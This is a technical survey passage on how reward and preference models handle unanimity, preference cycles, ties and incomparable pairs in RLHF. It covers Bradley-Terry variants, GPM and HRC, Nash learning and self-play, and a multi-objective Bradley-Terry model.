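The Borda count satisfies unanimity. If everyone has a consistent ranking and puts A above B, then A does at least as well as B against every other output, so its average win rate is higher. A reward model, however, has to calculate each output's score from features of the text, so it can't set the scores freely.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a *linear* reward model, which adds up weighted features, can then score B above A although everyone prefers A. The proof needs only two groups of people and two features. To adapt it to advice, suppose three outputs have these scores:

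| Output | Directness | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

Two thirds of raters add the two features together and rank the outputs in the order shown. The rest care only about directness, prefer less of it, and rank the outputs in reverse. Every pair splits two to one, so the best-fitting scores are equally spaced, about 0.47 apart. The first output differs from the second only by one point of directness, so a point of directness must be worth 0.47. The second is one point higher than the third on both features, but its score is also 0.47 higher, so practicality must be worth nothing.

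Suppose a near-copy of the third output has 0.99 points for directness and 1.03 for practicality. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, the larger group because its total is higher and the smaller group because it is less direct, but the reward model gives it a lower score. The training data in the proof include near-copies of all the outputs, but the weights barely change if the copies are close enough to the originals. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof but say that a correction restores the result.

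Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the finding to more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on their parameters. They explain that disagreement limits how large the weights can be, because large weights produce confident predictions, which will be wrong for one group or the other and raise the loss. Within that limit, the fit mostly reflects comparisons that are common or involve large differences between outputs, and it may get a small unanimous difference wrong.

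The theorem gives a different set of comparisons for each size of model. For example, the construction for polynomials of degree 2 uses eight outputs. A more flexible model could handle those eight but would fail on a larger set. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often a large reward model makes such mistakes on ordinary data. It also assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the weights.

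With better data, a linear reward model can respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it does when the differences between compared outputs all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, provided that at least two people's preferences point in different directions. Uniform directions alone do not guarantee this.

Nasipuri and colleagues found reversals, even of unanimous preferences, in real rankings that nobody had designed to produce them. In each group, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled 500 groups and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry model using 768 features from a general-purpose text encoder. The model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method for minimising such reversals lowered these rates to 0.44% and 1.72%. They measured both methods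 on the rankings used for fitting, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better on new statements.

### Close relatives on the leaderboard

Even when judgments contain no cycles, a leaderboard with one score per option fixes the exact odds for every pair, because the odds must multiply along a chain of comparisons. This follows from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

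In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out a weakness in the axiom with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. When two options differ in only a few details, people can easily agree on which is better. Choosing between either recording and something quite different is more a matter of taste. Similarly, output A+ clearly beats A, but the woman can't rank it against B.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes. They changed the Bradley-Terry formula to

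log-odds of A over B = k × (s(A) − s(B))

with k fixed at 1 for unrelated models and free to vary for related ones. For two versions of one model, k was 1.37. Votes between them were therefore as one-sided as Bradley-Terry would predict for a score gap 37% larger. At that value, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For models of the same generation but different sizes, k was 1.26. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

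These figures leave out ties, and the result for versions depends heavily on that choice.

| Treatment of ties | Versions of one model | Sizes of one generation | Other models from one lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's formula, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Davidson's formula, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Related models tie more often than unrelated ones, with ties making up 44% of votes between versions and 35% between unrelated models. Counting each tie as half a win therefore makes the results between related models look more even. All the values are still above 1, but the effect for versions is based on only 17 pairs of models. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, k for versions was 1.23 (95% interval 0.97 to 2.37), which is compatible with no effect.

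Shared details may not be the whole explanation, because related models also tend to do well on the same prompts and may appeal to the same voters, which could produce a similar pattern. Bakshi and colleagues tested Luce's axiom more directly by asking four LLM judges to choose among three answers. When they replaced an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one of the others, the near-copy took votes mainly from the answer it resembled. The log-odds of judges choosing the other original answer over the copied one rose by 0.10 across all prompts, but by only 0.03 within single prompts, an amount that chance could explain.

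A reward model scores single outputs, so these results don't automatically apply to it. Bakshi and colleagues found a similar effect in people's choices between summaries from the same language model (k = 1.17), but it did not appear in the training portion of that dataset on its own.

### The case for a single score

Giving each item a single score takes fewer numbers and judgments than comparing every pair. Ranking 129 language models takes 129 scores, while describing every pair separately takes 8,256 numbers. A reward model can pick the best of 100 outputs by scoring each one once, while comparing all the pairs would take 4,950 judgments. A score can also rank outputs that nobody has compared, and it gives reinforcement learning a clear quantity to maximise.

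More complicated statistical models may not predict votes much better. Bakshi and colleagues tested several on votes held out from training, including one that can represent cycles. Those that learned which pairs were unusual from votes alone reduced the average loss by at most 0.0002, from about 1.05, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs that had never been compared in the training data. A correction based on how closely the ranked models were related did slightly better, mainly because it predicted ties. It hardly affected the leaderboard, where no model moved by more than 8 Elo points and no two related models swapped places.

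This is good evidence for using single scores on leaderboards, where averaging over prompts removes most cycles. It is weaker evidence for using them in reward models, which have to score outputs for one prompt at a time.

Xiao and colleagues defend reward models on theoretical grounds. They prove that if exactly one person labels each pair of outputs, and the labels form a ranking, Bradley-Terry recovers that ranking. If one output wins all its comparisons, it gets the top score even when the others form a cycle. This is because, with one label per pair, an output's total wins equal the number of rivals it beat, so no other output can match one that beat them all. They argue that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, since developers seldom pay for more than one label per pair.

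The guarantee is limited because the "majority" for each pair is a single rater's preference. If 60% of people prefer C to A but the only rater who compares them prefers A, the fitted scores rank A above C. The theorem also assumes that every output can have its own score, so it doesn't rule out the reversals that Ge and colleagues found in linear models.

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest training on the majority's choice as a single label. The scores then rank outputs by how many other outputs they beat, which is the Copeland rule. If everyone ranks all the outputs, this respects both unanimous preferences and Condorcet winners, again provided that the reward model can give each output any score. But a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one. In the uneven cycle, A, B and C each beat one other output, so they would all get the same score.

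## Reward models and training methods that allow cycles

An ordinary reward model scores each output separately, so its predictions can never form a cycle. A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and two outputs together as input and predicts which output people will choose. It can predict A over B, B over C and C over A, because its three predictions don't have to fit a single ranking.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two drawbacks of comparing outputs in pairs. First, the model has to run once for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs among K outputs, so doubling the number of outputs roughly quadruples the computation. Second, swapping the two outputs in a pair can change the prediction. Developers shuffle the order during training, but this doesn't fully remove the effect, and running every pair in both orders doubles the number of runs.

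### Outputs as vectors

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model (GPM) reads each output once, as an ordinary reward model does, but gives it a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a score. In the simplest version each vector has two numbers. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

This product is *skew-symmetric*, meaning swapping A and B only reverses its sign, so the order of the outputs can't affect the prediction. Bradley-Terry is the special case where the second number is 1 for every output, which reduces the formula to a₁ − b₁.

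When both vectors have length 1, the product equals the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. An output then beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to any that is less than half a turn behind. Three vectors 120 degrees apart produce a cycle:

| Output | Vector | Beats | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | B | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | C | 0.87 | 0.70 |
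| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | A | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The full model also multiplies the product by a factor that depends on the prompt, which can make probabilities more or less extreme. In the uneven cycle of the previous section, people chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 60%. Bradley-Terry can't reproduce these percentages, but the full model can, with a factor of 2.21 and vectors about 95, 95 and 169 degrees apart.

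Larger sets of outputs may need longer vectors. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n numbers per output are enough to represent any log-odds among n outputs, but in practice they used two to eight. The model still produces only one number for each pair, so a pair that people can't rank gets log-odds near zero, like a tie.

The researchers tested GPM on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of outputs with AI ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They chose trios in which A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third, and treated those three results as preferences. GPM predicted every comparison correctly in all four of the resulting datasets, while Bradley-Terry's accuracy ranged from 50% to 63%. Bradley-Terry gives each output a single score, which can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. Its top accuracy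 of 63% was therefore close to the maximum of 67%, although the researchers liken its performance to random guessing.

This shows that GPM can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them. Nobody had said they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A overall.

### Adding a scalar reward

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines the two approaches. Its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) gives each output a scalar reward r as well as a vector:

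log-odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

The first part is meant to capture a ranking and the second the cycles, much as HodgeRank separates them.

The motivation is a case like the diners who disagree in a cycle about fast food but all prefer caviar. With two numbers per output, GPM can't represent this, because caviar would have to be less than half a turn behind all three fast foods, which would put them all within the same half circle. Outputs within a half circle can't form a cycle, because the one furthest back beats all the others. HRC can represent the case. If caviar's reward is 2 points higher and the vectors have length 1, the cyclic part can reduce that lead by at most 1 point, so HRC predicts that at least 73% of diners will choose caviar over any fast food.

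GPM can also represent the case with four numbers per output, two for the cycle and two for caviar's lead. The theorem also states that for vectors of any fixed length, there is some cycle that no output can dominate. But the proof fixes the vectors of the cycle's members in advance, building each one by repeating a single pair of numbers. This half of the theorem is therefore weaker than its wording suggests, because a model could learn other vectors for the same cycle that allow an output to beat every member, as the four-number solution does.

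In practice, HRC doesn't fully separate the two parts. The cyclic part is free of any ranking only if the vectors average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). The cyclic part alone therefore gave some outputs an average advantage of up to about 0.5, before scaling.

The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench 2, with the better of two vector lengths for GPM and HRC.

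| Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The paper also highlights HRC's lead on the benchmark's Ties subset. With each base model, HRC beat the best alternative by 0.98 percentage points, or one case out of 102.

### Where the gains come from

The ability to represent cycles can't directly explain higher scores on these benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, a model has to pick out correct answers from incorrect ones, and a model that gives each output a single score could do this perfectly. The gains must have some other cause, such as the extra parameters or easier training.

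The results are also sensitive to details. On the original RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues' two-number GPM beat Bradley-Terry by 5.5 points on Gemma 2B. The HRC paper reports a lead of 1.2 points after retraining both, mainly because its Bradley-Terry model was better. Removing the prompt-dependent factor from HRC lowered its Gemma average on RewardBench 2 from 57.63% to 56.49%, about the same as GPM's. But removing it from the version with longer vectors on Llama raised the average by 0.37 points.

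Both teams then used their preference models to train a chatbot and evaluated it on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. After three rounds of training, GPM led to higher raw win rates than Bradley-Terry in all four of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, but to lower ones in all four after a correction for answer length. In one comparison, the raw win rates were 48.3% with GPM and 44.2% with Bradley-Terry, and the correction reduced them to 37.7% and 42.2%. The GPM-trained chatbot's answers in that comparison were 20% longer on average.

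HRC's results on AlpacaEval were better, at least with the smaller base model. These are the length-corrected win rates after three rounds:

| Base of the preference model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC | HRC with changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40.08% | 40.25% | 43.00% | 44.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.56% | 41.14% | 40.62% | 41.90% |

In the last column, the researchers changed the weights of HRC's two parts from round to round. Their preferred schedule gives the scalar part a weight of 2 and the cyclic part a weight of 0 in the first round, so the model trains on an ordinary reward in that round. They also tried other schedules with the Llama-based model, always with weights that added up to 2.

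| Weight on the cyclic part in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66% |
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 40.62% |
| 0.00, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90% |
| −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15% |

The paper explains this pattern as a benefit of learning general quality before finer distinctions. But emphasising the cyclic part gave a worse result than plain Bradley-Terry, and reversing that part lowered the result by only half a point compared with equal weights. If cycles were an important part of the judge's preferences, reversing the cyclic part should have lowered the result more.

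A fairer test would compare these models with a model that has as many parameters but can only rank, using human judgments of all three pairs in a trio. But the closest evidence from people suggests that allowing cycles helps little. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted a model that can represent cycles to Arena votes, it hardly improved predictions.

### Training when no output is best

A cycle in a preference model also means there may be no best output to train towards. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock loses to one who always chooses paper. The only strategy that wins as often as it loses against every opponent is to choose each option at random a third of the time.

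Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, applies this idea to language models. Two models answer the same prompt, and each tries to write outputs that people will prefer to the other's. The method looks for the model π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither model can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Because the two sides have the same options, an equilibrium model wins at least half the time against any opponent. Social choice theorists call this equilibrium mixture of options a *maximal lottery*.

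In the mixture for a cycle of three outputs, each output's share is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. In the uneven cycle, the margins above 50% are 40 points for A over B, 40 for B over C and 10 for C over A. The shares of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 40 to 10 to 40, or about 44%, 11% and 44%. Bradley-Terry ranks C last, but C appears as often as A in this mixture because C beats A.

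Developers can't solve the game directly for every possible text, so they approximate it through *self-play*, in which the model competes with its own outputs. In self-play preference optimization (SPPO), the method behind most of the AlpacaEval results above, the model writes several outputs for a prompt. A preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the frequent winners more likely:

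new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(η × P(y beats the current model))

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose a model plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Counting ties as half a win, rock wins 45% of the time against this mixture, paper 65% and scissors 40%. With η = 1, the new shares are 47%, 35% and 18%. As paper becomes more common, scissors starts to win more often, so the shares keep circling.

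The theorems for these methods therefore concern the average of the models from all rounds. This average approaches an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The experiments above ran for three rounds and tested the model from each round, so they don't show that any model had reached an equilibrium.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* lists eight methods that followed the original. One, from Zhang and colleagues, replaces the win probability with the log-odds. This gives large majorities more influence and changes the equilibrium of the uneven cycle slightly, to 46%, 8% and 46%.

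### Whether mixing protects minorities

Liu and colleagues, who proved the earlier theorem on cycles in small panels, also showed when Nash learning mixes outputs. If there are no ties and no penalty for drifting from the original model, the equilibrium is a single output exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, because an opponent can beat a model that always gives any other output. Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three outputs, whereas fully optimising a reward leads to one output unless the top scores are equal.

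They argue that Nash learning can therefore preserve minority preferences. This protection depends on majority preferences forming a cycle. If 51% of people rank output A first, A is a Condorcet winner and the model will always produce it, whatever the other 49% prefer.

Even when the model mixes outputs, the shares may not match the sizes of the groups that favour them. Suppose people belong to three groups with the rankings in Condorcet's example:

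| Ranking | Share of people | Share of the group's favourite in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48% | 48% |
| B, C, A | 26% | 4% |
| C, A, B | 26% | 48% |

The last two groups are the same size, but the model produces C twelve times as often as B. A beats B by a wide margin, so B adds little to a strategy designed to withstand any opponent.

The mixture can also exclude an output. Liu and colleagues give an example with four outputs that form a cycle, where the equilibrium gives three of them equal probability and the fourth none. The fourth beats one of the three by two to one but loses to the other two by the same margin, so it wins only 44% of the time against the mixture.

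Their analysis assumes that each person can rank all the outputs. A mixture makes less sense for a single person whose preferences are cyclic. If the woman with the ageing father prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Nash learning will give her one of the three at random, and whichever she gets, she will prefer one of the other two.

### A chain of improvements

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it prepares for the strongest possible opponent. Their alternative, published in June 2026, repeatedly replaces an output with one that people tend to prefer to it. The chance of moving from x to y is

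P(x → y) ∝ (original model's probability of y) × e^(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) measures how strongly people prefer y to x, for example as log-odds. The next output depends only on the current one, which makes the process a Markov chain. After enough steps, the share of time spent on each output settles down, and these shares are the method's answer.

When a single score explains all the preferences, one step is enough. The current output x then affects every possible move equally, and the method gives the same result as RLHF. The guaranteed rate of convergence is slower the further the preferences are from fitting a single score.

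The uneven cycle shows how the methods differ. Suppose the original model writes A, B and C equally often. Reward-based training uses the HodgeRank scores (0.60, 0 and −0.60), and the other two methods use log-odds. Any penalty for drifting has strength 1.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| Nash learning with the penalty | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| Markov chain | 44% | 28% | 28% |

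Both newer methods produce C more often than reward-based training does, because they account for C's win over A. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two methods give nearly the same answer when a single score nearly fits the preferences. In that case, the first round of training approximately reproduces RLHF and the second makes most of the correction for cycles, so further rounds may not be worth running. These results are theoretical and don't show which of the three mixtures people would find most useful.

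### Removing cycles as errors

Other researchers treat cycles as mistakes and remove them. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have several LLM judges compare the same outputs, and add up the votes to weight each comparison. They then break every cycle by deleting comparisons with as little total weight as possible. Finding the best set of deletions is too slow for large problems, so they use an approximation. The remaining comparisons determine a ranking.

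In the uneven cycle, this method would delete C's narrow win over A and rank the outputs A, B, C. In a symmetric cycle, all three steps have the same weight, so the choice of which to delete is arbitrary, and that choice determines which output comes first.

Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o produced at least one cycle on 64% of programming problems and 38% of maths problems. Each problem had ten outputs, which form 120 trios. If trios were independent, these figures would imply cycle rates of only about 0.9% and 0.4% per trio, which are compatible with the low rates found for GPT-4-Turbo.

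Removing cycles helped the judges choose better answers. When three small models judged ten answers from a larger one, average performance on five benchmarks rose from 54.87% to 56.05%. Four of these benchmarks consist of programming, maths or other questions with checkable answers. On these, a cycle that includes both right and wrong answers must contain an error, because at some step a wrong answer beats a right one. Performance also rose on the fifth, AlpacaEval, from 30.98% to 32.44%.

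Hu and colleagues also prove that with enough judges, their method will almost certainly recover the true order. But they assume that a true order without cycles exists, that judges make errors independently, and that each judge gets each comparison right more than half the time. The theorem therefore can't show that a cycle is an error, and it doesn't cover judges that share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

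*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes cycles from the data used to train a judge. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared pairs of outputs from 14 language models, with each pair presented in both orders. When its two answers disagreed, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. They then found groups of outputs linked by loops of wins or ties, ranked the outputs in each group by number of wins, and discarded the judgments that didn't fit the ranking. This removed about 20% of the data.

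They trained one smaller judge on the remaining data and another on all of it. On average, the share of outputs in inconsistent groups was 64.28% for the judge trained on all the data and 50.50% for the other. Deleting a random 20% of the data had little effect on this share, so the improvement came from which judgments they removed. Agreement with people rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four questions in 650.

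Their measure also overstates how common inconsistency is. If a judge's comparisons of seven outputs all fit one ranking, except that the last output beats the first, all seven belong to one loop and the measure is 100%. It also counts harmless patterns of ties as inconsistent, such as the one among the three drafts in Luce's semiorder.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting criteria can cause cycles. They give the example of three answers whose rankings by rigour, vividness and richness follow Condorcet's pattern. Their own procedure would handle this case badly, because it would remove the conflict from the data used to train a judge. Every answer has the same number of wins, so the procedure labels all three pairs as ties. The original judge had to name a winner each time, so none of its six judgments matches a tie, and the procedure deletes them all.

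Before deleting a cycle, developers could repeat the comparisons to check that it isn't noise. If the cycle persists, they could ask for separate judgments of qualities such as rigour and vividness to see whether a conflict between those qualities explains it. With several human raters, they could also check whether each person's choices fit a ranking. If they do, the cycle comes from disagreement between people, and deleting it would discard some of their sincere votes.

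## Reward models that can say two outputs are incomparable

The pairwise models in the last section can represent cycles, but they can't distinguish a tie from a pair that nobody can rank. A model of all four answers listed in the first section needs a separate probability for "cannot be ranked". Drago and colleagues, who wrote that list, proposed such a model in July 2026. They designed it for trajectories, the sequences of actions that an agent takes, but the mathematics also works for outputs.

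The researchers assume a single judge with several objectives, such as practicality and gentleness. The reward has one component for each objective, and the judge's answer depends on how far two outputs differ on each of them. The researchers can't observe these differences, so they have to infer the objectives from the judge's labels.

### What the model must predict

The model has to meet four requirements, which concern extreme cases:

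- If the first output leads by the same amount on every objective, and that amount keeps growing, "the first is better" becomes the likeliest answer.
- If it trails by the same growing amount on every objective, "the second is better" becomes the likeliest.
- If all the differences shrink to zero, "equally good" becomes the likeliest.
- If it leads on some objectives and trails on others, always by the same growing amount, "cannot be ranked" becomes the likeliest.

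The judge can still make mistakes, because the requirements specify only her most likely answer. The last requirement applies even when the first output wins on two of three objectives and loses on the third, so the model doesn't suit someone who goes by the majority of her objectives.

### The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model

Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the first output's lead on each objective, T for the sum of these leads, and x̄ for their average. The spread of the leads is

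S = √[(x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + …]

It is zero when the output's lead is the same on every objective, and large when the output is far ahead on one objective and far behind on another. Each of the four answers has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of the four weights.

| Answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| The first is better | e^(T/2) |
| The second is better | e^(−T/2) |
| Equally good | e^α |
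| Cannot be ranked | e^(γS + β) |

The constant α controls how often the judge calls equal outputs a tie. A higher γ makes her more sensitive to conflicts between objectives, and β sets how readily she answers "cannot be ranked" when there is no conflict.

In an example with two objectives, let α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the first output leads by 3 on one objective and trails by 3 on the other, T is 0 and S is √18, or about 4.24. The weights are 1, 1, 1.65 and 69.6, so "cannot be ranked" has a probability of about 95%. The last column of the table shows what an ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts when its score is the sum of the objectives.

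| Leads | First better | Second better | Equally good | Cannot be ranked | Bradley-Terry: first chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% | 50% |
| (3, 3) | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% | 99.8% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% | 50% |
| (3, 0) | 30% | 2% | 11% | 57% | 95% |

Bradley-Terry predicts an even split whether two outputs conflict sharply or are identical. The new model distinguishes these cases. Among answers that name a winner, it gives the same odds as Bradley-Terry, because the first weight divided by the second is e^T. Those odds depend only on totals, so the model can't represent cycles. With one objective, the spread is always zero, and removing the fourth answer then leaves Davidson's model of ties.

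The last row of the table shows a flaw at these settings. The first output is better on one objective and no worse on the other, so the judge should have no trouble ranking the pair, yet her most likely answer is "cannot be ranked". This happens because the spread measures how unequal the leads are, whether or not they favor different outputs. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives the problem disappears if γ is below about 0.707. With γ = 0.5, the judge prefers the better output 48% of the time and cannot rank the pair 31% of the time. However, this also lowers the probability of "cannot be ranked" for (3, −3) from 95% to 70%. With three objectives, γ has to be between about 0.31 and 0.61 to avoid the flaw and meet the original requirements. With four or more, no value of γ does both.

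The model also fits the small-improvement test. The woman with the ageing father scores output A (3, 1) on practicality and gentleness, output B (1, 3) and the corrected A+ (3.2, 1). With γ = 0.5, the probability that she cannot rank the two outputs is 53% for A against B and 55% for A+ against B. It rises because the correction improves A on practicality, where A was already stronger.

### Why no such model has a convex loss

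A loss is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex when the score is a weighted sum of known features, so training can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more objectives, no model meeting the four requirements has a loss that is convex in the leads for every answer.

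In the example above, suppose the leads move in a straight line from (−3, 3) through (0, 0) to (3, −3). The loss for the label "cannot be ranked" is 0.05 at both ends and 1.54 in the middle. A convex loss could not be higher in the middle than at both ends, so this loss is not convex.

A model might avoid the hump by making "cannot be ranked" equally likely all along the line. The proof rules this out by assuming that all four losses are convex and following the line to infinity in both directions:

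1. At both ends, "cannot be ranked" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability approaches a limit above one quarter. Its loss therefore levels off in both directions. A convex curve can do this only if it is flat, so the answer has the same probability p everywhere on the line.
2. In the middle, "equally good" is likelier than p, so p must be below one half.
3. "Equally good" must die out at both ends. If it approached a positive limit at one end, convexity would prevent it from being less likely there than in the middle. It would then be likelier than "cannot be ranked" at that end, which breaks the last requirement.
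4. At the ends, the two answers that name a winner therefore share the remaining 1 − p. Neither can reach p, so each has more than 1 − 2p, which is above zero. Their losses also level off in both directions and must be flat.
5. If three of the probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. "Equally good" dies out at the ends, so it must be zero in the middle too, where it should be the likeliest answer.

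Training can therefore settle on a solution that isn't the best. Part of the researchers' bound on the resulting error shrinks as labels accumulate. The rest doesn't shrink and is proportional to how often the judge answers "cannot be ranked". For two objectives, they also give a procedure that finds the best solution by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three objectives open.

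This matters less for large reward models, which are neural networks and have non-convex losses anyway. There is also some evidence that the problem is mild on small tasks. In *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a master's thesis that preceded the paper, Bianconi fitted an early version of the model ten times to the same kind of simulated data, and the final losses ranged only from 5,201.8 to 5,204.7.

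The thesis also includes a convex alternative, which drops "equally good" and gives "cannot be ranked" a constant weight. This version has the same form as a model of ties, so it predicts "cannot be ranked" most often when two totals are equal, whether the outputs are nearly identical or in sharp conflict. Bianconi fitted both versions to 5,000 simulated labels that followed the spread-based model. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, the convex version's predictions were about 16 times as far from the true probabilities as the spread-based version's.

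### What the labels reveal about the objectives

Among the answers that name a winner, the odds are e^T, so they reveal the total lead T. The frequency of "cannot be ranked" answers reveals the spread. With two objectives, these two numbers nearly determine the leads. If the total is 0 and the gap between the leads is 6, one lead must be 3 and the other −3. A large and varied set of comparisons determines everything except which objective to call the first. The labels don't name the objectives, so a developer would have to read examples to learn that one was gentleness.

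The scale of the conflict also remains unknown. The labels depend on γ times the spread, so doubling every spread and halving γ leaves them unchanged. Researchers have to choose γ themselves, and a bad choice can mislead them. Suppose the true leads are 3 and 0. If the chosen γ is twice the true value, the learned leads are 2.25 and 0.75. If it is half the true value, they are 4.5 and −1.5, and a clear improvement looks like a trade-off. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a γ that is too high over one that is too low. Overestimating γ pulls the learned objectives closer together and narrows the range of compromises that a system can explore. If γ is twice the true value, weights from 0 to 1 on a learned objective correspond to weights from 0.25 to 0.75 on the true one.

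With three objectives, even knowing γ isn't enough to determine the leads. Leads of (6, 0, 0), a pure gain, and (−2, 4, 4), a trade-off, both have a total of 6 and a spread of √24, so the model gives them the same probabilities for all four answers. One is a rotation of the other around the line on which all three leads are equal. There are infinitely many such rotations, and any of them can be applied to every comparison at once without changing the probabilities, so collecting more labels doesn't help.

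Training a system on only one learned objective could then do harm. In this example, the first learned objective equals two thirds of the second true objective plus two thirds of the third, minus one third of the first, so maximising it would work against the judge's first objective. The guarantees for three objectives are strongest when the weights on the learned objectives are close to equal.

The total is always recoverable, however many objectives there are. It is an ordinary single score, so the model produces the same ranking that Bradley-Terry would and also estimates which pairs the judge would decline to rank.

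### Choosing the number of objectives

The model takes the number of objectives as given. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) had already studied how to find this number from a partial order in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. The fewest objectives whose Pareto ordering can reproduce a partial order equals the smallest number of complete rankings that all match the partial order on the pairs it ranks and do not all agree on any other pair.

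For the woman's three outputs, that number is two. The rankings "A+, A, B" and "B, A+, A" agree that A+ is above A and disagree about everything else. In general, finding the number is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of options grows. Even approximating it is hard. A fast method can find a number that is sufficient, which is the size of the largest group in which no two options can be ranked against each other, but this may be far more than necessary.

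These results assume an exact partial order, but real labels contain mistakes, so a developer would more likely fit the model with two objectives, then three, and check which version predicts new labels better. A developer who already knows which qualities matter can ask about each one separately, as some projects do for helpfulness and harmlessness. This takes more questions per pair, but it sets the number and meaning of the objectives in advance.

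### From a grid world to real judges

The 2026 paper's only demonstration is a small simulation. An agent walks for 20 steps on a five-by-five grid, with rewards for reaching a corner, staying near the top row and keeping away from two obstacles. The judge, a program that followed the multi-objective model, labelled 5,000 pairs of walks, and the researchers gave the learner the true value of γ. With the obstacles removed, the learner recovered both remaining objectives well, apart from constant shifts. With all three objectives, its estimates of the other two included part of the obstacle penalty, as the theory predicts. The simulation illustrates the mathematics but can't show whether people answer as the model assumes.

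The theory also assumes that each objective is a weighted sum of known features. To identify the weights for k features, the comparisons must include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences between outputs. Nasipuri and colleagues' experiment used 768 text features, which would require at least 295,296 distinct differences, more than the number of pairs in Anthropic's public dataset.

Pooling labels from several people would cause another problem. Suppose half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. The model can't give either preference more than a third of the probability, because the requirements force "equally good" to be likelier than both when the totals are equal and there is no conflict. Firm disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators chose different winners, at least one of them with more than a slight preference, on 24% of the pairs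 in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The four-answer model is therefore better suited to one rater at a time.

### Partial orders as training data

A simpler approach allows gaps in the data but keeps a single score. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, treat each piece of feedback as a partial order. Their loss compares each item with everything that the feedback places below it. Apart from a constant for the reliability of the source, the probability for one item is

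P = e^(item's score) / [e^(item's score) + the sum of e^(score) over all items below it]

Suppose someone ranks A above both B and C but doesn't rank B against C. If their scores are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, A's probability is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.65 + 1.11), or about 0.55. Nothing is ranked below B or C, so they add no terms to the loss, and training doesn't favor scoring one above the other. If the total loss falls below ln 2, the scores agree with every ordering in the feedback.

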